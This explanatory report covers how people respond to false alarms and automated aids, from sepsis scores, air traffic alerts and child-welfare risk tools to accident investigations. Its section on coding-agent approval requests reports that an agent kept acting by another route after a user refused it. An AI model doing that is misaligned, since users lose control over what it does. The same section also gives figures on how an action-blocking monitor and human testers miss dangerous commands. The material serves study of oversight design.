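Researchers can count missed alerts more accurately for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because most patients who have it eventually get a diagnosis or treatment that appears in their records. Epic, which makes medical records software, sells a model that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals use it.

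In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside evaluation of the first version. They looked back at 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals and counted a stay as flagged if the score ever reached 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

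The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis. If the hospital had checked only flagged patients, it would have found the false alarms but not the 1,709 misses. The hit and false alarm rates correspond to a low d′ of about 0.5, so lowering the threshold to catch more cases would also have flagged many more patients without sepsis.

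Staff had also recognised most of the 843 flagged cases themselves. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each patient it might have helped staff treat sooner.

Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. The researcher considers that definition imprecise and not very meaningful to patients or hospitals.

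Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan. They note that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which may have contributed to its poor results. An alert that follows a doctor's antibiotic order can be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

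To compare the health systems fairly, Wong and colleagues set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The required score ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold that works in one health system may be badly wrong for another. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version was better in every health system and at every threshold.

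Two other evaluations ran the second version without showing staff its scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used records from three hospitals around Boston. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The shares of visits flagged in the last three rows of the table were calculated from the published rates.

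| Evaluation | Version | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits with sepsis | Share of all visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 33% | 12% | 18% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 60% | 13–26% | 5–19% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 62% | 14.5% | 14% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 82% | 11% | 21% |

The second version catches far more cases, but most of its alarms are still false. Sepsis occurred in only about 3% of visits in the three newer evaluations, so even a good detector would be unlikely to have a much smaller share of false alarms.

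The 60% figure also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without the result of a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the proportion was highest, counting them as misses would reduce the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%.

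### What counts as a false alarm for sepsis

The model's results also change with the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits and found between 2,366 and 5,832 sepsis cases, depending on the definition. The probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it ranged from 85% to 94%. The same alert could therefore be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another.

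All these counts depend partly on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture, such as a blood sample to test for infection, and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having sepsis, so if the model sent no alert either, the miss would be recorded as a correct rejection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert would count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the old version had already been sending alerts and the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version arrived. The silent evaluations partly support this view. Their alerts could not have influenced doctors, yet their positive predictive values were similar to the lower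 ones that Wong and colleagues found.

Counting visits also doesn't show how many alerts staff receive. A patient may have a dozen high scores during one stay, but counting by visit treats them as one flag. Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether the score had recently passed the threshold and whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or from six false alarms per true one to 24. They argue that the usual method also favours the model because patients without sepsis often leave within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm.

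Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours so that staff receive fewer of them. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the model predicted little better than chance which patients would soon develop sepsis. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced the alert that would have come shortly before sepsis began. Their result may exaggerate the harm, since a nurse who has seen the first alert may still be watching the patient while later ones are muted.

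These evaluations measure how often the model is right, not whether the alerts saved lives. The silent ones could not have shown that, and Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to measure deaths or other outcomes. The model's accuracy limits how much it can help, but the benefit also depends on what staff do after an alert.

### Air traffic controllers who didn't ignore false alerts

Records from air traffic control show how people respond. When software predicts that two aircraft will come closer than the rules allow, it sends the controller a conflict alert. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks from around the time of 497 such alerts at five American facilities. The tracks showed whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course or height, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft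 came too close.

False alarms made up 47% of these alerts, but they didn't seem to make controllers cynical (the cry-wolf effect). Controllers at facilities with more false alarms didn't respond to true alerts more slowly or less often, and their aircraft didn't come too close to each other more often.

The gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues did find a cry-wolf effect with a similar share of false alarms, 44%, so that share can't explain the difference between the two results. A better explanation is that controllers often didn't need the alert. Wickens and colleagues found that they frequently acted before it sounded, since they were already watching the traffic and could see the conflict developing. The alert was a backup to their own judgement, and a false one gave them little information about how closely to watch.

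Two further reasons seem plausible, although the radar data don't test them. Controllers can check an alert quickly by looking at the two aircraft on the screen, while the students' gauge was hard to read. Many false alerts may also have been understandable, like the "unnecessary" alarms in driving research, because the aircraft were approaching each other before one turned as planned.

The evidence is limited. With only five facilities, an effect would have to be large to stand out from their other differences, such as how busy they were. All five had many false alerts, so the comparison doesn't show how controllers would behave with very few. Because the researchers started from the alerts, their data leave out any conflicts the software missed.

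Other measurements give a higher share of unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at facilities handling traffic between airports were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This method works well for finding alerts that changed nothing, but it can't be used to test for a cry-wolf effect, because a true alert that a controller ignored would look like a nuisance.

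In some systems, a much larger share of alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a system covering high-altitude airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. Controllers there would see about one alert a day and a true one perhaps twice a year. The American result came from facilities where about half the alerts were true, so it is weak evidence about whether people would keep responding when almost all alerts are false.

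### Child-welfare staff with the wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study wrong recommendations in decisions about real children. Staff on the county's hotline for reporting possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to send each case for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 from government records, such as earlier contact with child welfare, the courts or health services. If the predicted risk that a child would have to be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

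The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data, mainly because database searches had wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided. They point out that a randomised trial of deliberately wrong scores would have been unethical, and that people in a laboratory might treat an invented report of abuse differently from a real one. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

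Staff did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but they investigated more of the high-risk ones and fewer of the others. They investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% before the tool was introduced.

Staff also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong.

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
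|---|---|
| Marked as mandatory, all cases | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Staff investigated these cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores, and the investigations were usually justified. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. But nobody checked the families that staff decided not to investigate, so the records can't show how many at-risk children staff overlooked.

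Staff were less reliable at correcting scores that were too high. Below the highest range of scores, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. They still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. Some of those families may have been investigated because of the fault, but the number is unknown because the call itself might have justified an investigation whatever the score.

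Staff could correct for many of the tool's errors without noticing that it was broken. If a family had a long history with child welfare and the tool wrongly counted it as zero, the history was still in the county's records, and the caller may have described a serious situation. A person who weighed this evidence would investigate the case despite its low score.

One result suggests that the cases with wrong scores were unusual in other ways. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, staff investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. But the investigation rate for such cases rose by 13 percentage points when the tool arrived, which is hard to explain if the displayed score made no difference. The fault may have mostly affected families with long records, whose cases staff would have investigated anyway. If so, the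 comparison overstates how well staff would catch errors in ordinary cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could see the original records and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The physicians in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment had no second source of information, and many had little experience. They did much worse when their machine failed. De-Arteaga and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who join the hotline after the tool's introduction may not develop the same skill at judging cases.

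### An AI that decides how many radiologists read a scan

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in everyday breast screening, with a randomised comparison and a follow-up that counted missed cancers. In Sweden's programme, two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to AI-supported screening. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

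This was a cautious form of task allocation, because the AI's score determined only whether one or two radiologists read a scan. Suppose one radiologist finds 80% of cancers and two find 88%. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the chance of finding it drops from 88% to 80%, whereas it would drop to zero if the AI could clear scans by itself.

AI-supported breast cancer screening reduced the work of reading scans by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that the false-positive rate was no higher.

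Sorting alone can't explain why the radiologists found more cancers. If they had read every scan as before, removing second readings could only have reduced the number found. The AI's output presumably changed how they read, for example by making them look harder at scans with a high score. The trial therefore tested the AI's advice as well as its sorting, and its results don't separate the two effects.

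The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that appear before the next round or within two years. Their number is the closest available measure of missed cancers, although some probably grew after the scan, so no reader could have seen them.

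HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which news reports described as a 12% reduction. That is about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance alone would often produce. The trial was designed to test whether the AI-supported method was worse by more than a set margin, and it wasn't. That is a strong result for a method that needs 44% less reading, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer cancers of the more aggressive types among the interval cancers, but these figures are based on even fewer women.

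The trial is much better evidence than the online delegation experiments for letting a machine sort cases, because its readers were professionals, cancer was as rare as usual, and the researchers waited long enough to count missed cancers. It also tested a safer arrangement, so it doesn't contradict the poor results that Xu and colleagues got when their AI answered most questions alone.

### Approval requests from AI agents

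AI agents that write software are a new source of alarms. They can run commands on a user's computer, including commands that delete files or publish private data, so many of them ask for permission before they act. If each request counts as an alarm for a possibly harmful action, these agents work like a detector with its threshold set almost as low as possible, which misses few harmful actions but raises alarms that are nearly all false.

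Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, meaning that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Plans are probably easier to judge, and users may reject one because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous.

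A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless and reasonable, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking. As with other alarms, finding out whether people miss dangerous commands requires cases in which the right answer is known.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers who were using Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", a program that checks an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

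| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Letting either the tester or the program stop a command would have raised this to only 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, though the people who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through fastest from the start.

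These figures come from the company that sells the tool, which published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so judging auto mode also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless ones. The article gives only a partial indication of this, reporting that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one blocked action.

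Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they exclude harm that the safety systems missed.

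Many users turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. An independent study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), suggests that this contributes to problems. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file's code will do. Because the study started from reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

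People who turn off approval requests may still be supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every command to monitoring the agent's work in general, much as the air traffic controllers watched the traffic instead of waiting for alerts. Monitoring works only if they are watching when something goes wrong, and it becomes harder as agents work alone for longer.

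*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the user no longer knew whether it was respecting the limit. The study suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone and ask for extra confirmation if it can't, which would make them a form of graded alarm.

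## Accident and incident investigations

Records from everyday use rarely show what a machine missed, but an accident investigation often starts from a miss or from a false alarm that somebody acted on. Investigators work backwards through recordings, instrument data and interviews to find out what the machine signalled, what people did, and who had set the machine up that way. Before the accidents in Guam, Washington and Tempe, Arizona, engineers or managers had switched off, blocked or delayed a safety response to limit false alarms.

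### A low-altitude warning switched off at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hillside about three nautical miles from Guam's airport, at night and in rain. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

Controllers at Guam had a system that warned them when an aircraft flew, or was about to fly, dangerously low. It gave many false warnings, so in 1993 FAA technicians developed software that blocked every warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar. Because the system's range was 55 nautical miles, this left it working only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which covered less than 4% of the original area and did not include the airport. The FAA intended the change to be temporary, but it was still in place two and a half years after it took effect in February 1995. FAA inspectors noted the blocking in 1995 as requiring no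 action and did not mention it in 1997.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, simulated the flight with the original settings. It found that the warning would have reached the radar controller 64 seconds before impact, which it considered enough time for the controller to tell the airport tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to climb (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022).

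| Seconds before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| 64 | The blocked system would have warned the radar controller |
| 12 | A working cockpit alarm called "minimums"; a climb begun now would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet |
| 9 | The cockpit alarm called "sink rate"; the first officer replied "sink rate okay" |
| 6 | The first officer called for the captain to abandon the landing; a separate radar system showed controllers a silent warning |
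| 4 | The captain began to abandon the landing |

The crew did not comply with a working alarm, and they also lacked the protection of another that the FAA had switched off. The captain was tired and seemed unsure whether the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was working, although the crew knew it was out of service. The NTSB gave the crew's poor preparation, flying and monitoring as the probable cause, and the switched-off alarm as a contributing factor.

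Even with those 64 seconds, the warning might not have saved the flight. Three parties would have had to act in turn, and if each had an 80% chance of doing so in time, the chance of all three succeeding was only 51%. An accident in Maryland ten months earlier gives another reason for doubt. A small aircraft crashed in woods after the same kind of system had given four warnings, and none of the controllers remembered seeing or hearing them. An investigator who visited the radar room found the only loudspeaker for the warnings covered with heavy paper and what looked like masking tape.

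The FAA restored the Guam system 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to produce fewer false warnings. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have had about 16,000 in the two and a half years of blocking. Checking them at ten seconds each would have taken about 45 hours, which even a modest chance of preventing the crash would have justified. This calculation leaves out the possibility that controllers would have become used to 18 false warnings a day and ignored the true one. Still, the quick repair suggests that the FAA could have reduced the false warnings without switching off nearly the whole system.

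It also had earlier evidence of the danger from a 1989 accident, when an airliner approaching Kansas City flew too low and struck power cables. The FAA had blocked the same kind of warning in that zone to reduce false alerts. In response, the NTSB asked the FAA to keep such zones as small as possible.

### Avoidance commands blocked near the ground in Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner, flight 5342, collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) includes findings on blocked alerts and nuisance alerts.

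The airliner's collision-avoidance system gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory announces "Traffic, traffic", and a resolution advisory tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The system blocks resolution advisories below about 900 feet during a descent. The NTSB's *Airplane Systems Presentation* (2026) describes this limit as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. When engineers first chose it, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing. Later equipment could report whether an aircraft was on the ground, so the system could have filtered out many of these false advisories, but nobody changed the limit.

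The crew of flight 5342 heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. They were trained not to manoeuvre on that advisory alone, and they were busy turning towards the runway. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. The collision happened at about 278 feet above sea level, far below the minimum altitude at which the system issues avoidance commands.

The NTSB simulated the accident with a newer collision-avoidance system modified to give commands down to 300 feet, which reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. This result depends on pilots following the commands, which the board thought probable because the airline trained its crews to do so promptly. It does not show how many false commands the lower limit would produce in ordinary landings. The board therefore recommended that the FAA study whether lowering the limit would be safe, and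 require the change only if it was.

The control tower's conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before the collision. These alerts were common there, with five in the last 18 minutes. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, and warns that this can make controllers less responsive to the important ones. In this case, however, the controller was talking to another helicopter when the alert began, and reacted after about six seconds. The controller asked whether the Army crew could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. One of the crew pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, and the crew did not hear the words "pass behind". They answered that they had the airliner in sight, but they had not positively identified it.

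The cry-wolf effect therefore does not explain well what happened in the tower. A more plausible explanation is that the alert looked and sounded the same whether aircraft were on diverging paths or seconds from a collision. The controller had to judge how serious each conflict was while handling both helicopters and airliners, and the NTSB also criticised combining those jobs. The board recommended alerts that vary with the severity of the conflict. As in the cockpit experiments, such graded alarms will probably help only if their levels are informative.

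The helicopter crew also carried tablets with an application that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but the sound did not play through their helmets, and they could not have heard it over the noise of the helicopter. Army pilots also seldom looked at the tablets when flying low along these routes. A designer who counted only whether the application detected the airliner would record a hit, even though the warning could not reach the crew.

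The NTSB considered the limits of the alerting systems a contributing factor rather than the main cause. It put more weight on the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and on the practice of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other.

### Braking delayed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian crossing the road. The car's sensors had detected her about six seconds earlier, when it was travelling at 43 mph, according to the preliminary findings described in Streetsblog SF's *How Uber’s Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). It was travelling at 39 mph at impact.

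The software kept reclassifying what it had detected. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that after each change, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement. It therefore could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

About a second before impact, the software determined that a collision was coming. A feature called "action suppression" then held back braking for one second while the system alerted the driver and handed over control. Uber's engineers had added this delay to keep the car from braking or swerving violently in response to false alarms. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that the car, a modified Volvo, also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking inactive. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to possible interference between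 Volvo's radar and Uber's sensors.

By a rough calculation, immediate hard braking one second before impact would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. At 43 mph, a car covers about 19 metres in a second and needs about 26 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road. Six seconds before impact, the car was still about 115 metres away and had more than enough room to stop. The failure to predict Herzberg's path was therefore the larger error, and the delay removed the last chance to make the collision less severe.

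The driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. The NTSB's 2019 final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road and the automated system because of distraction by a mobile phone. An attentive driver might well have seen Herzberg in time by watching the road throughout, but not by responding to the handover, since few people can look up, understand a situation and brake within a second.

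Uber had made two decisions about task allocation that worked badly together. It automated nearly all of the driving, which left the driver with little to do and made it easier to stop watching. It also relied on that driver to respond in emergencies, when a response could not wait. A designer who delays emergency braking needs the driver to be attentive all the time, and so needs a way to check that the driver is paying attention.

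### Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft

Whereas Uber relied on a person to respond in an emergency, the US Army left much of the decision to fire to its Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to a study by the think tank CNAS (2017). Three aircrew died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the system had misclassified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles, once as a ballistic missile and once as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

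In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first, so one team's machine error led a second team to make a wrong decision.

False targets were more common than these incidents suggest. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, writes in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the system sometimes showed incoming ballistic missiles where nothing existed and at other times identified US aircraft as missiles. The operators had to work out which targets were real.

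The main difficulty was the very low base rate of enemy missiles. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two aircraft shot down represent one mistake in about 20,000 flights, but two of 11 engagements, or 18%. Riggs's article gives three in 12, which probably includes the incident in which the US aircraft fired on the battery.

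The Defense Science Board traced part of the problem to how the Army had divided the work between operators and software. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned in training to trust the software. The procedure was badly suited to the war in Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers expected, when a pause to check could get people killed. Even in Iraq, crews had little time to question a classification because the missiles had a short range.

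A sceptical Patriot crew would also have had little evidence to challenge the machine. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radar systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Crews often had no second source comparable to the family records that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could use to check a wrong score.

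The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over major actions. An Army Research Laboratory team had already reached a similar conclusion. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the team criticised "undisciplined automation" and asked the Army to reconsider how much expertise crews needed. Both changes seem sensible, but their benefit depends on better information, because pausing before an action does not help a crew that has no information to check.

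The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. A procedure that required confirmation might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through. The evidence is not enough to determine how likely that was, and the Defense Science Board says the data are often insufficient even to establish the exact causes of the incidents.

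### A false report about a Chinese ship

A case from spring 2026 rests on unnamed sources. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

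*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN cited four anonymous people familiar with the incident. That article, Mehta's article and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) all repeat CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

The AI's part in this error is harder to establish than in the other cases. The Straits Times reports that an analyst misidentified the ship's cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI. If the AI supplied the identification and the analyst accepted it, this was a commission error, like those of the physicians who followed mistakes planted in ChatGPT's output. If the AI only helped write up the analyst's own mistake, it might still have made matters worse, because fluent text can make a weak claim look well supported.

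Either way, the false alarm reached the military as a finished intelligence report rather than as a signal that still needed verification, so readers could reasonably assume an analyst had already checked it. Several people may act on a claim because each believes someone earlier has verified it. Labels showing which claims came from an AI and which a person had confirmed would make that assumption easier to check.

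The role of AI in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed. Press reports citing US officials partly blame over-reliance on AI, while Palantir, which supplied the targeting software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, according to that month's Newsweek article "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI".

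### Why accidents are a biased sample

Investigators see the costs of suppressing alarms, as in these accidents, far more often than the benefits. They investigate crashes that a blocked warning might have prevented. There is no crash to investigate when a controller with fewer false warnings to deal with notices another aircraft in time, or when Uber's car avoids a rear-end collision by not braking for a harmless object. A designer who learned only from accident reports would therefore tend to set alarm thresholds too low.

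Accident reports also lack a comparison group. Suppose investigators study four crashes and find that the warning system was restricted at three of the airports. If three-quarters of all airports restrict the system, the restriction has no apparent connection with crashes. If only one airport in 20 does so, crashes are 57 times as common at airports with a restriction. The accident reports would be the same in both situations. After the Guam crash, the FAA reported that all but two of its 192 low-altitude warning systems in service were working properly, so a restriction as extensive as Guam's was probably unusual. But the FAA didn't compare accident rates under different settings.

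Hindsight can distort even a careful account of an accident, because investigators know which alert was important and can replay the final minutes repeatedly. The controller in Washington heard that alert as one of five within 18 minutes, and the Guam warning would have been one among thousands. It is easier to establish that a response was physically possible in the time available than to establish what a busy person would probably have done.

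Knowing the outcome may also affect which causes seem important. For the Guam and Tempe accidents, the NTSB's statements of probable cause begin with the crew and the driver, and treat decisions by the FAA and Uber as contributing factors. For the Washington collision, the statement begins with the FAA's decisions about the helicopter route. The accidents differed, but in each of them the people directly involved made mistakes under conditions that others had created. How much blame an organisation receives therefore depends partly on how far back investigators trace the causes.

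The Washington investigation counted some similar events that ended safely. Between January 2018 and February 2025, the NTSB found 4,067 encounters near the airport in which an aeroplane came within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on one of two routes, including 348 at 500 feet or less. These figures show that the danger had existed for years, but they don't include which alerts the crews received or how they responded. It is therefore unclear how often a traffic advisory was enough to keep two aircraft apart, and how often they missed each other by luck.

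Even a partial count of this kind is hard to obtain for errors in intelligence reports. The mistake about the Chinese ship became public because people spoke to reporters. Without knowing how often analysts catch such errors at their desks, we can't tell whether the incident was a rare failure of a good system or a lucky escape in a system that seldom catches them.

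## How the errors are measured and weighed in judging a team

An accident investigator can concentrate on the one alert that mattered, but anyone choosing between two alarm systems, or deciding whether a team is good enough, has to count all the errors and decide how much each kind matters.

Damacharla and colleagues considered 188 articles and found more than 100 measures for human-machine teams, but no agreed set for comparing one team with another. They divide the measures into those for the human (such as stress and situation awareness), the machine (such as how long it can work unattended) and the team (such as task success). They also group the measures by purpose, placing false alarms, decision accuracy, and false-positive and false-negative "interaction rates" under efficiency, and task allocation under the mission.

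None of these is among the ten measures Damacharla and colleagues recommend. For the human, they chose judgement, attention allocation, mental computation and human error. For the machine, they chose its state, its errors and the attention it demands, and for the team, productive time, cohesion and interventions. The machine measure "errors" also covers hardware faults, and the review gives no general formula for it. Damacharla and colleagues wanted well-studied measures that apply to everything from bomb disposal to health care, which may explain why they left out more specific ones.

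Some of the ten measures could make a bad team look good. Productive time is the sum of the time the machine works alone, the time the person works manually as planned, and the time the person spends on unexpected takeovers. If the drones in the earthquake example spent an hour searching the wrong valley, that hour would count as productive, and so would the time the operator spent correcting the mistake. A machine's attention demand, the share of time a person must spend on it, would look better if the operator stopped checking its alerts.

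### Measures for alarms

Suppose two alarm systems monitor the same 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real events. System A detects 95% of the events and gives false alarms in 10% of the other cases. System B detects 80% and gives false alarms in 2%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| Alarms that are true | 8.8% | 28.8% |
| Cases classified correctly | 90% | 98% |
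| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.93 | 2.90 |

A has the better hit rate, and B has the better positive predictive value and overall accuracy. Each of these figures is easy to inflate. A device that always signals has a perfect hit rate, and one that never signals classifies 99% of these cases correctly. d′ is harder to inflate because moving the threshold doesn't change it if the theory's assumptions hold. But d′ is nearly the same for A and B, which behave like one detector at two settings, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them.

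Scores that combine the two kinds of error rank the two systems differently. A scores higher on the Youden index (0.85 to 0.78), which is the hit rate plus the share of non-events correctly left alone, minus 1. B scores higher on F1 (0.42 to 0.16), which is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the positive predictive value.

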